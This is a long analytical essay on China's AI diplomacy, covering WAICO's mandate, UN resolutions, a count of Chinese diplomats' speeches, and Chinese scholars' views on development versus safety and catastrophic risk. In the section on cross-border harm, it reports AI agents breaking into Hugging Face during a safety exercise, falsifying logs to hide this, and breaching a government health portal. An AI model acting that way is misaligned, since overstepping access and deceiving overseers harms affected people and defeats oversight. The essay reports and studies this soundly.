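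Point 12, the plan's capacity-building clause, includes mutual recognition of safety assessments. A small country that can rely on a foreign test need not repeat all of it, and may learn how to run one. On the plan's own terms, then, some capacity-building is safety work, and development and safety are not simply opposed. But point 12 does not specify how much capacity-building should be safety work, so a government could satisfy it entirely with sales events and data centres.

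### What WAICO's members agreed to

WAICO is the first of these projects with its own organs and income, so its mandate is a better test than a list of proposals. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the agreement article by article and describes four purposes (Magliveras 2026): human-centred AI available to all, international cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, a narrower AI divide, and joint action on AI risks together with "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. The organisation covers only civilian AI.

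WAICO's functions, which determine what its staff do, favour development even more strongly. Article 3 lists six: a platform for matching supply and demand among members; cooperation on capacity-building; alignment of strategies, rules and technical standards; science and open source; global governance in step with the UN; and work with other international organisations. None of these gives staff the task of testing models, collecting reports of accidents or warning members about a dangerous release. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for former Soviet states, likewise names standards, interoperability and open source as the main functions.

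Under WAICO's function on rules and standards, members could still agree on a common test for dangerous abilities and call it a technical standard. Magliveras also raises the hypothetical possibility that WAICO might adopt legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty.

A Council of all members makes decisions. Two-thirds of members make a quorum, and if every effort to reach consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. With all 29 founders as members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 votes could then carry a decision if nobody abstained. Under the rules as described, China has no veto. Members worried about frontier AI could in principle set up a working group on it against China's wishes, although China, as the host country and the member with the most AI expertise, would have many informal ways to discourage them.

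The numbers could be much smaller at the start, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, and both would have to agree. Magliveras thinks this low threshold should let the organisation start early but could leave its future in doubt if few others ratify.

WAICO's 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kenya. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports eight later accessions: Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Dominica and Georgia. SESEC counts all 37 countries as members. That may be premature, because Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes five of the eight signing on 31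 July, and a signature normally comes before ratification.

China is the only one of the 37 with a company near the AI frontier. The United States, Britain and France are absent, and Magliveras expects the European Union to stay out because it has its own binding AI rules. WAICO therefore could not restrain most of the companies that build the strongest models, even if its members wanted it to. Its members mostly buy AI, so it is natural for them to ask for help with buying and using it. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical ability, and questions how the organisation will balance capacity-building against governance standards. But members could also ask China for access to its models before release or for its test results.

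WAICO's funding may also influence what it does. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, with possible allowance for poverty. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations, provided it does not distort WAICO's aims, and WAICO may earn revenue from joint projects. A platform that brings ministries together with AI suppliers could bring in money, while a team that found a supplier's model dangerous would be more likely to lose some. A Secretariat short of funds would therefore have a reason to favour the platform, though the agreement does not require it to.

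### Why order on the page is weak evidence

A topic's position in the table, where innovation is at the top and safety near the bottom, does not reliably show its importance. China's 2023 initiative lists help for developing countries last of eleven proposals, below privacy and ethics committees, and its 2025 plan puts capacity-building two places after safety. Yet hardly anyone who has followed Chinese diplomats at the UN would believe that the AI divide is among their lowest priorities.

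Drafters order lists for many reasons. Many diplomatic texts start with opportunities and then turn to challenges. The 2026 action plan roughly follows the steps of building an AI industry, from data and chips to applications, staff and rules. A text's emphasis also depends on who drafts it. The planning agency wrote a plan for cooperation and development. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a separate text, released the same day, on ethics, risk management and governance capacity, which the industry ministry helped to guide. Reading only one of these texts would give a lopsided view of Chinese policy.

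The order of items in these texts also changes more slowly than their content. Between the 2025 plan and the 2026 chair's statement, officials restored the demand for permanent human control and added items on frontier models and agents, but innovation stayed near the top.

Mandates and resources are better evidence of priorities than wording is, because a government has to staff an office it gives a task to, and money for one programme is not available for another. Deadlines also let outsiders check whether anyone did the work. By this measure, development ranks above severe risk more clearly than it does in the wording of the texts. Xi's July pledges gave numbers for training places, weather-warning systems and application centres, and WAICO adds a standing organisation. For severe risk, the Chinese-led texts offer no budget or office of their own, only support for the two UN bodies, which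 cover much wider subjects.

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, according to an AI-generated summary of a Caixin Global article (2026). The fund may provide more money for capacity.

The mandates are better evidence of what China wants from its foreign policy on AI than of how it would settle a conflict between development and safety. China can order its own companies to test a model or delay its release under Chinese law, without an international organisation, whereas training officials from Zambia or Cambodia is inherently international. A diplomatic text with no provisions on risk is therefore compatible with strict rules at home. Training also costs little compared with a frontier model, so China's willingness to pay for it shows little about what Beijing would do if safety measures threatened a large industry.

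The texts only hint at how such a conflict might be resolved. The 2025 plan calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", and the chair's statement calls for open-source development "in a responsible manner". Both phrases let a government withhold some technology, which a strict version of the priority claim would not allow. But neither text specifies what makes a technology sensitive or who decides.

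### How much of this is usual at the UN

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first major AI resolution of 2024. Member states adopted it on 21 March as resolution 78/265, more than three months before the Chinese one. Its title, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", fits easily with China's argument because it presents AI as an opportunity, development as the goal, and safety as a quality the systems should have.

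The American text does contain a firmer instruction, which calls on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. This limits AI, and a government that obeys must give something up. But the limit concerns how people use AI systems and how that use affects human rights, so a company could train a model of any strength without breaching it.

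In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future as resolution 79/1, with an annex on digital cooperation called the Global Digital Compact. The first of the compact's five objectives is to close digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals, and the fifth is the governance of AI. Although AI governance is listed last, it led to the two new institutions, the scientific panel of experts and the regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue. Many of the items above it got less. The Assembly settled the terms of both institutions in August 2025, and the Dialogue held its first session in July 2026.

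Development tends to come first in UN texts because most members want it and can agree on it. The UN already has shared development goals, with staff and reporting systems, so drafters can give an AI text an agreed purpose by tying it to them. Governments also deal with military AI in separate resolutions, as Magliveras notes, which keeps some of the gravest dangers out of the civilian texts. He is scathing about the results, arguing that none of the UN's AI initiatives can lead to binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

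The order can also change with the host. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, China signed a declaration that concentrated on frontier AI and the possibility of catastrophic harm. China's own initiative, issued about two weeks earlier, had quite a different starting point.

Other countries have since moved toward China's emphasis on development. Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), in a Fudan University report on trends in global AI governance, note that safety was less prominent at the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026, where governments preferred to discuss development, innovation and investment. They also note that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and that the G7 issued a statement on AI for prosperity. A Chinese research centre has an interest in showing that other countries now share China's priorities, but these events are public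 and easy to check. Yao and colleagues say the international community still treats safety as a bottom line, but access, capacity and industrial use are becoming the more prominent agenda.

The material around development is more distinctively Chinese. The 2023 initiative pairs the equal right to AI with objections to exclusive blocs, technology monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which in Chinese diplomatic usage usually means sanctions and export controls. Respect for sovereignty and different political systems also recurs from 2023 to the WAICO agreement. When drafting in March 2024, the United States could agree that poor countries need AI and still refuse to sell chips to China. The Chinese texts are written to make that position harder to defend.

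### A count of Chinese speeches

Dominik Mierzejewski and Martyna Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Lodz in Poland, tried to measure the emphasis instead of inferring it from a few documents. They collected the Chinese texts of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, using the website of China's UN mission. They used text-analysis software to mark passages under seven headings: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security and military affairs, and hegemony and the West. They then counted how often two headings applied to the same passage.

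Development was the largest heading, with 2,764 of 8,451 marked passages, or about a third. Society and security each had a little under a quarter. AI had 322, less than 4%, so it was still a minor subject for Chinese diplomats. When they discussed AI, they mostly connected it with development (165 overlaps, or 40% of the total) and governance (121, or 29%). Security accounted for 54 overlaps, or 13%. Criticism of the West accounted for only 7, or 8 with mentions of the United States included.

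Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the topic, so these shares may overstate its link to AI. One correction is to divide each overlap by the total number of passages under that heading. If each overlap is a single passage, AI appears in about 6% of the passages on development, 3% of those on security and almost 19% of those on governance. By this measure, China's diplomats link AI most closely to governance. They still link it about twice as closely to development as to security, compared with three times in the raw counts.

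Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also found that the diplomats did not discuss data governance, cross-border data flows, intellectual property, the dominance of private companies, or China's own use of AI for surveillance and algorithmic control. The diplomats said little about how to enforce the principles they promoted. The researchers conclude that China is vague on purpose, because broad ideas such as fairness and inclusiveness attract many supporters while committing Beijing to very little.

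The documents fill some of these gaps in the speeches. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included lawful and orderly data flows, personal privacy, patents and software copyright in the 2025 plan, and the chair's statement a year later covers property rights in data. The documents also omit enforcement and domestic surveillance, which makes those omissions more telling. The charge of deliberate vagueness is plausible, but counting passages cannot establish a motive. Diplomats from most countries use broad language at the UN, often because more specific wording would not win agreement.

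A more basic limit is that frontier risk was not one of the study's seven headings. A warning about loss of control could have gone under security, governance or AI alone, and sorting is harder still because *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The 54 security overlaps could mostly concern cyberattacks and military AI, or they could include many remarks about human control. The paper reports no check on whether two people would mark the same passage the same way, and its text and table give different counts for the smallest heading (196 or 232 passages).

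The study also has no comparison group. If American, Brazilian and Indian diplomats connect AI with development just as often, the 40% reflects how diplomats talk at the UN more than anything particular to China. Repeating the study with speeches from a few other countries, and with a separate category for severe risks, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

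## How Chinese scholars and scientists defend or dispute the ordering

Chinese scholars and scientists have more room to disagree than China's diplomats at the UN, who have to defend an agreed position, and they differ on when safety should hold development back. Few challenge the precondition claim, that safety is impossible without development; some accept it and others never raise it. Several oppose the priority claim, that development should come first when the two conflict. Web searches have not found any of these writers discussing the slogan that lack of development is the greatest insecurity, so it would be wrong to call them its critics or supporters.

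### Development as a source of safety

Zhang Dongdong, a lecturer at the School of Marxism of Dalian Maritime University, provides a theory for the development side in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The Three Global Initiatives and a New Approach to Global AI Governance") (2024). The paper describes deficits of AI governance in development, security and civilisation, matching Xi's three global initiatives. On development, Zhang argues that AI-driven growth could erode developing countries' comparative advantages or deprive them of the chance to industrialise, and that these countries have little money to spend on governing AI and little say in the rules.

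The article calls development the material basis of security, and so accepts the precondition claim in a general form. It also calls development the root of global AI governance, which sounds like the priority claim. But its practical advice is to consider safety first at every stage, from design to operation. On whether innovation or regulation should lead, Zhang Dongdong recommends balancing everyone's interests and, where they conflict, finding the form of cooperation that brings the most benefit to all. That advice is little help to a regulator who must decide whether to let a company release a model.

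The abstract of Zhang Dongdong's article faults Western countries for "priority development" (优先发展), yet the article lists "development first" (发展优先) among the core principles of China's Global Development Initiative. The two positions are consistent if the question is whose development comes first. Zhang objects to rich countries getting ahead and setting the terms for others, and wants governments to attend first to the needs of poorer countries.

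Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, of the School of Marxism at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics in Chengdu, make the clearest claim that AI development is a precondition for AI safety. In *China's Approach and Strategic Practices in Advancing Global AI Security Governance*, Liu and Xu (2025) write that without breakthroughs in AI technology, it is hard to solve the safety problems that arise as AI develops. They therefore treat China's own progress in AI as the foundation of its safety strategy.

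This may be because they trace some failures to flawed model design or insufficient training, and a better model should have fewer such failures. That is plausible for invented facts and calculation errors, but much less so for misuse, because a model that writes better software can usually write better malicious software too.

Liu and Xu mostly list progress in chips, computing power, language technology, industry and staff. They note that China's total computing power ranked second in the world in 2022 and praise DeepSeek. This is evidence that China has developed AI, but it does not show that Chinese AI became safer as a result.

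Tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research academy under the industry ministry, suggest that AI development does not automatically bring safeguards. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, and the models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to bypass their defences. CAICT rated nine of the models as medium risk and two as high risk.

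Liu and Xu call for giving development and security equal weight, rather than putting development first. They say the two constrain as well as influence each other, which acknowledges the conflict that Jie Dalei thinks the official metaphors hide. They also want developed countries to give poorer ones technical help so that the poorer countries can deal with AI risks themselves. Their examples of Chinese help include a supercomputing centre in Zimbabwe and an AI-assisted cybersecurity system that the company Sangfor has installed in several Southeast Asian countries. The cybersecurity system directly defends against attacks, but the supercomputing centre will make Zimbabwe safer from AI only if somebody uses it for that purpose.

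In an essay on AI and biological threats, Xiao Xi, dean of the School of International and Public Affairs at Jilin University, warned that models stripped of their safeguards could make it easier for terrorists to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material. She also noted that developing countries struggle to access biological databases that are critical for safety. This supports the narrow claim that safety capacity depends on access to such resources, since a laboratory may need a database to recognise a threat. It does not imply that the laboratory's country needs a frontier model, and Xiao does not rank development above safety in AI Safety in China's summary of her essay.

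Yao Xu, secretary general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, defends the equal-weight claim. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), Yao describes China's approach as "two hands, both strong". Yao warns that risks could spiral out of control if innovation runs ahead of governance, and that poor governance could stifle innovation. Yao also asks developers to consider security from the earliest stages of research. The article does not address whether a country needs AI development to be safe.

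### Who defines the danger

People who argue about whether development makes a country safer assume some agreement on what the dangers are. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, doubts that this agreement exists. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), she argues that scientists' warnings about human survival lead to joint declarations and then to renewed competition because defining the risk has become part of the competition.

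Dong argues that nuclear blasts and climate change can be measured, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest risk from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines. Governments and companies can therefore choose the definition that suits them. American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics extends its experience of regulating data. Dong says China does this too, describing its claim that AI safety is a "global public good" as a narrative that challenges Western dominance.

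Dong sorts national positions too neatly. By the time she wrote, the US government had renamed its AI safety institute, and some of the people who warn most insistently about loss of control work in Beijing. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it has something to gain. Dong accepts this last point, writing that solid technical research, emergency plans and practical safeguards "remain essential" however people define the risks.

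Dong does not address the precondition claim, but her reasoning applies to it. Treating a lack of development as a danger is also a way of defining risk, and it directs attention away from AI companies and toward export controls. She does not draw that conclusion. She proposes letting different models of governance compete and learn from one another, without seeking a single global framework. That could work well for discrimination or fraud, where one country can study another's mistakes, but it would work badly for a catastrophe that affected everyone the first time it happened.

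### Against the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticise the comparison of AI's dangers to those of nuclear weapons. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), Su and Jia (2025) respond to Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who wants to restrict the spread of frontier AI, and to António Guterres, who in 2023 called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

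They first object that nuclear technology and AI spread differently. Nuclear technology came from secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses, whereas AI has advanced through open research and becomes valuable as people in many fields adopt it. They compare AI with electricity, which took about 50 years to raise productivity across the economy. On this view, a country gains power from a general technology by spreading it widely, so strict controls would sacrifice much of the benefit.

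Su and Jia also argue that a nuclear inspector knows what to look for but not where it is, while AI regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" because neither can predict which harms will appear or where. Governments can also monitor uranium, plutonium and the large plants that process them much more easily than algorithms and data.

Su and Jia expect nuclear-style controls to widen the AI divide. They add that governments that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty constrained latecomers might rush to develop AI before similar rules took effect. Anyone proposing a bargain for AI like the one in that treaty would have to prevent such a rush. The danger is limited, though, because very few countries could build frontier AI in time.

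Su and Jia's description of AI fits its everyday uses better than the training of the largest models, which takes thousands of specialised chips that governments can trace. They come close to conceding this when they recommend controlling the important components through which the technology spreads, rather than its final form. Advanced chips seem an obvious example. Yet they condemn the American chip controls of January 2025 as Cold War thinking. They cite DeepSeek as proof that such a blockade fails, while admitting that it may not show that China has broken through the blockade.

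The premise that nobody can predict what a new system will do is equally awkward. It may well mean that rules written for nuclear plants are a poor fit, but it also adds to the reasons for testing the system before releasing it.

Su and Jia worry that badly chosen controls would leave the most serious AI risks unmanaged. They do not argue that development should override safety, and they do not discuss the precondition claim directly. They suggest comparisons with the internet, biotechnology and food safety, and regulators of food and biotechnology do keep some products off the market. Requiring tests of a handful of the largest models would avoid most of their objections, because it would not affect ordinary uses of AI.

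### Slowing down, and powers to stop

Since 2023, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has argued for slowing parts of AI development. In March of that year he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that developers were experimenting too early and too aggressively with risks nobody was ready for, and that even six months would not be enough to prepare (Shen, 2023). He wanted each technical advance to come with an advance in safety and ethics.

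In an essay that June, Zeng described two ways AI might threaten human survival. A future superintelligence might compete with people for resources. Much simpler systems might also cause a disaster, either because malicious people get hold of them or because the systems, with no understanding of life or death, make errors nobody could foresee. He considered the simpler systems the more urgent problem. Like many official speakers, he presented safety work as a way to keep AI development steady and healthy.

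By 2026 Zeng's emphasis had changed. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said developers can handle familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending, testing and upgrading their models. This is close to Liu and Xu's view of technical progress. But Zeng thinks superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence beyond the human level in every respect, is a different problem. He thinks the usual way of teaching models human values, which trains them on people's judgments of their answers, will probably not work on it.

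Zeng therefore rejects the priority claim for superintelligence without addressing the precondition claim. He said that safety must come first, and that developers should not weaken safeguards for fear of making a model less capable. In his view, it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. He also hopes that a superintelligence could develop empathy and moral intuition, but the published excerpts do not explain how anyone would check that it had done so rather than only appearing kind.

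In the same interview, Zeng praised China for coordinating development and safety, so he evidently considers a slowdown compatible with official doctrine. He does not oppose the development agenda either. In November 2025, he gave a lecture in Beijing titled *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (Yenching Academy, 2025).

The computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former Baidu president Zhang Yaqin and the policy scholar Xue Lan, all Tsinghua professors, had endorsed a more detailed set of limits in May 2024. They were among the co-authors of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*. The article estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and recommended that large technology companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety.

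The article disputes the idea that AI will automatically become safe as it becomes more capable. Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers cannot solve the main safety problems just by training bigger models with more computing power. Larger models are harder to interpret, and more capable ones can better exploit weaknesses in the tests. People must learn to make powerful AI safe before they can rely on it for defence.

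This contradicts Liu and Xu only if "breakthroughs in AI technology" means more capable models. If the phrase includes better ways to test and control models, both sides could agree that safety depends on research but disagree about which research to fund. Bengio and colleagues did not discuss whether a country needs its own AI industry to be safe.

Three prominent Chinese academics co-wrote an article that proposed limits on AI development. Rules would tighten automatically when AI reached certain levels of ability and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Governments would prepare to license exceptionally capable systems and to halt their development if necessary. China's proposals to other governments do not include capability thresholds. A joint article cannot show how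 strongly each academic supported each measure.

Zhang Yaqin has also given a lower figure for safety spending. Yicai reported that he told the China Development Forum in Beijing that AI developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risks and should "simultaneously develop and govern". He considered the risks of current models manageable but expected them to rise quickly as AI moved into physical and biological systems. His position gives development and governance nearly equal weight and does not make either a precondition for the other.

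He and Yao raised severe risks again in April 2026, at a London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series they founded in 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They called on countries to work together against cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

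The World Internet Conference, whose annual meeting the Cyberspace Administration of China organises, published a report in November 2025 that called for both wider participation and limits. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. According to AI Safety in China, the report warned that AI could endanger strategic stability, international security "and even human survival" through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

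The experts objected that only a few countries take part in cross-border testing of frontier models, and proposed a larger system centred on the UN. That fits a precondition claim about safety capacity, though they did not make the claim explicitly. They also proposed shared early-warning tools and joint restrictions on using AI in sensitive fields related to missiles and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an emergency, international protocols would allow countries to suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of a model. The protocols would apply only once someone had identified a catastrophic risk, so their use would depend largely on who had the authority to declare one.

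Zhou Hui, deputy director of a research office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Law, would give that authority within China to the State Council, the central government. He wants an AI law to include a "safety valve" letting the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also rejects "develop first, regulate later", and so denies the priority claim. He does not address the precondition claim in the newsletter's summary, but he wants the law to promote development as well as prevent harm. He acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

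Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, compares severe AI failure with the Chernobyl disaster. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Two-Stage Control to Four-Stage Avoidance"), Weng (2025) proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Su and Jia's objections to copying non-proliferation policy hardly apply to this comparison, which is about preventing domestic accidents. In the abstract, Weng calls for firm limits but does not discuss whether development is necessary for safety.

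How urgent such measures seem depends partly on how one weighs a remote disaster against a common harm. In a November 2025 safety report, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this very severe but unlikely soon, though it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Bengio and colleagues had argued that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. If safeguards take ten years to develop and the danger is eight years away, waiting for the technology to mature would be a mistake. CAICT compared AI risks only with one another, so its ranking doesn't show whether any of them is greater than the danger of developing too slowly.

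### What publication in state media suggests

State media have given space both to warnings about AI's risks and to Dong's scepticism about such warnings. A commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng for the 2026 article on superintelligence, which China Daily published in English under a headline that included "Better slow than sorry". Weeks later, China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the views of Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, on the risks of AI agents. Both articles carried a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. People's Daily also interviewed Xue Lan in July 2026 about the dangers of AI and China's responsibility for governing it, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs.

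Editors evidently regard a call to slow superintelligence as acceptable. This may be partly because China Daily's editors want to present China to foreign readers as responsible, but Wenhui Bao had published Zeng's defence of a pause in Chinese three years earlier. The subject is also fairly safe, since slowing a technology that does not yet exist does no immediate harm to any ministry or company. An article asking the government to delay a particular Chinese model, or to scale back its plans to spread AI through the economy, would better test what editors will publish.

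Published articles also cannot show what editors refused or what writers decided not to submit. Zeng's praise for coordinating development and safety may be sincere, or it may have made his call for caution easier to print. The economist Zhang Ming used the same kind of approved language to argue that China worried too much about security. Both men can endorse an official formula and still disagree, as long as neither attacks the formula.

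Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come directly from Xi, and that intellectual leaders help inspire and shape it. The World Internet Conference report had an unusually direct route to officials because the conference's organiser is also the country's lead AI regulator. But the official accounts of that year's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

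## Whether putting development first raises catastrophic risk

Most of the case for capacity-building concerns countries with too little AI. Critics worry about the few countries that have the most, and China is now one of them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI development can cause severe harm far beyond the developer's own borders.
2. Limits on it need early agreement among the leading states.
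3. A government that treats slower development as insecurity will find such limits harder to accept.
4. Putting development first therefore raises catastrophic risk.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, comes close to making this argument. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he wrote that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often invoke a long-standing Party phrase when they discuss AI: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." He did not name any of them, so it is hard to know how they meant it, but the slogan evidently circulates in debates about AI policy, if not in official statements on AI. Sheehan thinks it helps keep catching up with the United States among the Party's top priorities. He also called binding agreements on frontier AI "a long shot" because of mutual suspicion and the pressure to be first, both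 of which would exist without the slogan.

### How strong the premises are

Recent events support the claim that harm can cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The article adds that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These break-ins were far from mass death, but Australians had no say in how an American company trained or tested its agents, and they would have had none if the damage had been worse.

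Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, provides the best evidence that governments need to start negotiating early. In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that this statement took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly any reasonable person would argue the opposite. Beijing was wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. China and the United States would give up far more by limiting frontier AI training, so governments that waited for a dangerous system before negotiating would probably finish too late.

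A government can restrict its own companies without a treaty. But a country that acts alone bears the whole burden, and its rival may use the time to overtake it.

Sullivan also gives reasons to expect difficulty that don't depend on what the two governments believe about development. Like Su and Jia, he thinks AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear technology. In the United States, many competing private companies build AI systems. Experts also disagree about whether AI will take decades to spread or lead to superintelligence within a few years.

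The premise about doctrine is the weakest. The slogan is compatible with delaying one kind of system, so the premise depends on a stronger belief, that every delay reduces security. Someone who believes this will see months spent on testing as a danger, and will tend to see a foreign proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep China weak.

Such a belief would be a real obstacle to limits on AI, but it is hard to say how much of that obstacle comes from doctrine. A government that fears falling behind a powerful rival would dislike limits even without the doctrine. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to study a technology about as dangerous as AI in which China had no rival. The doctrine probably does make it harder for officials to urge caution, because anyone who argues for delay has to explain why it is not the failure to develop that the Party warns about.

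### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how more AI can make one country safer and the world less safe. The numbers measure expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a poor country that adopts more AI cuts its expected loss from 10 to 6, for example through better flood warnings and medical care, while misuse of AI adds 1. A country at the frontier already has most of these benefits, so building a more powerful system cuts its domestic loss by only 1. But the new system also adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster with a global loss of 1,000, which is an expected loss of 5. The frontier country would bear a tenth of that expected loss, or 0.5.

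| Whose losses | Reduction in loss | Added expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor adopter | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Frontier developer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| World as a whole, when the frontier developer goes ahead | 1 | 5 | −4 |

"Lack of development is a danger" is good advice for the poor adopter. The frontier developer's government could also truthfully say that the new system makes its own country safer, but the developer gains 0.5 while the rest of the world loses 4.5. Xi's 2014 sentence was about most Asian countries, which resembled the adopter, whereas China now also has to make decisions as a frontier developer.

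In this example, the world as a whole loses whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, but a developer that bears a tenth of the damage loses only when the chance is above 1%. Between those figures, a government that looks after its own country will approve a system that the world would be better off without, even if nobody is reckless or dishonest.

With more developers, an agreement could help even selfish governments. If three identical countries each gain 1 from their own system and lose 0.5 to the risk from each of the three systems, each ends up 0.5 worse off than if none had built one. But a country that stopped alone would give up its gain of 1 and avoid only 0.5 of its losses, so each has a reason to continue unless all three stop together.

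The result depends on several assumptions, including that frontier work doesn't benefit other countries. If two poor adopters needed the new frontier system to get their gains of 3 each, the world would gain 2 overall instead of losing 4. This is the strongest argument for putting frontier development first, although clinics and weather services can probably do most of what they need with older models.

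The calculation also leaves out rivalry. Staying ahead of a competitor might be worth another 5 to the developer and make it much more eager to continue, but if the competitor lost 5 as a result, the world's total would not change.

The one-tenth figure is a poor guide when the risk is extinction, because the developer's country would lose everything. Its leaders might refuse to accept even a very small chance of that. Nobody knows the real probability, and a government that wants to build a system has an incentive to believe a low estimate.

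### More states in governance

Defenders of China's approach can reply that capacity-building lowers catastrophic risk because it helps more states take part in governing AI. A government that can test models can refuse to buy unsafe ones, and if enough governments did so, developers would lose sales. A country with working regulators is also less attractive to a company that wants to move its data centres away from strict rules.

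Both effects are plausible, but neither applies to a system that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in began in an exercise, so a foreign ministry could not have prevented it by declining to buy a product.

The reply works better for help with safety itself. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers published *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*. According to Sheehan, the report called on governments to fund tools for assessing risk and share them through an international network of safety institutions. He compares this to the United States giving the Soviet Union technology to prevent accidental nuclear detonations during the Cold War, because some safety devices are worth giving even to an enemy. No comparable device existed for AI when he wrote.

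Wide membership also slows agreement, since nearly 200 governments usually take longer to agree than the two or three whose companies build the strongest systems. If the danger is close, the smaller group matters more, and most of the countries that China trains are not in it. Those countries would matter much more if frontier AI became cheap enough for dozens of countries to build.

### What Chinese warnings commit China to

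Chinese leaders now mention loss of control, so putting development first has evidently not kept the subject off their agenda. Their attention to AI safety predates Xi's July 2026 speech. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

In the decision, that line comes in a passage on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biological threats, while a separate section deals with online content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. But the official commentaries differed. One described the risks as affecting jobs, privacy and international norms, and a later article in People's Daily called for research into keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

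Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer read the plenum more confidently. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) cited an official study guide, which Xi helped edit, that linked AI safety to national security. He saw growing evidence that the leadership was aware of potentially catastrophic risks and was considering what to do about them. The link to national security gives AI safety powerful supporters in government, but it places the subject with officials who also regard technological weakness as a threat.

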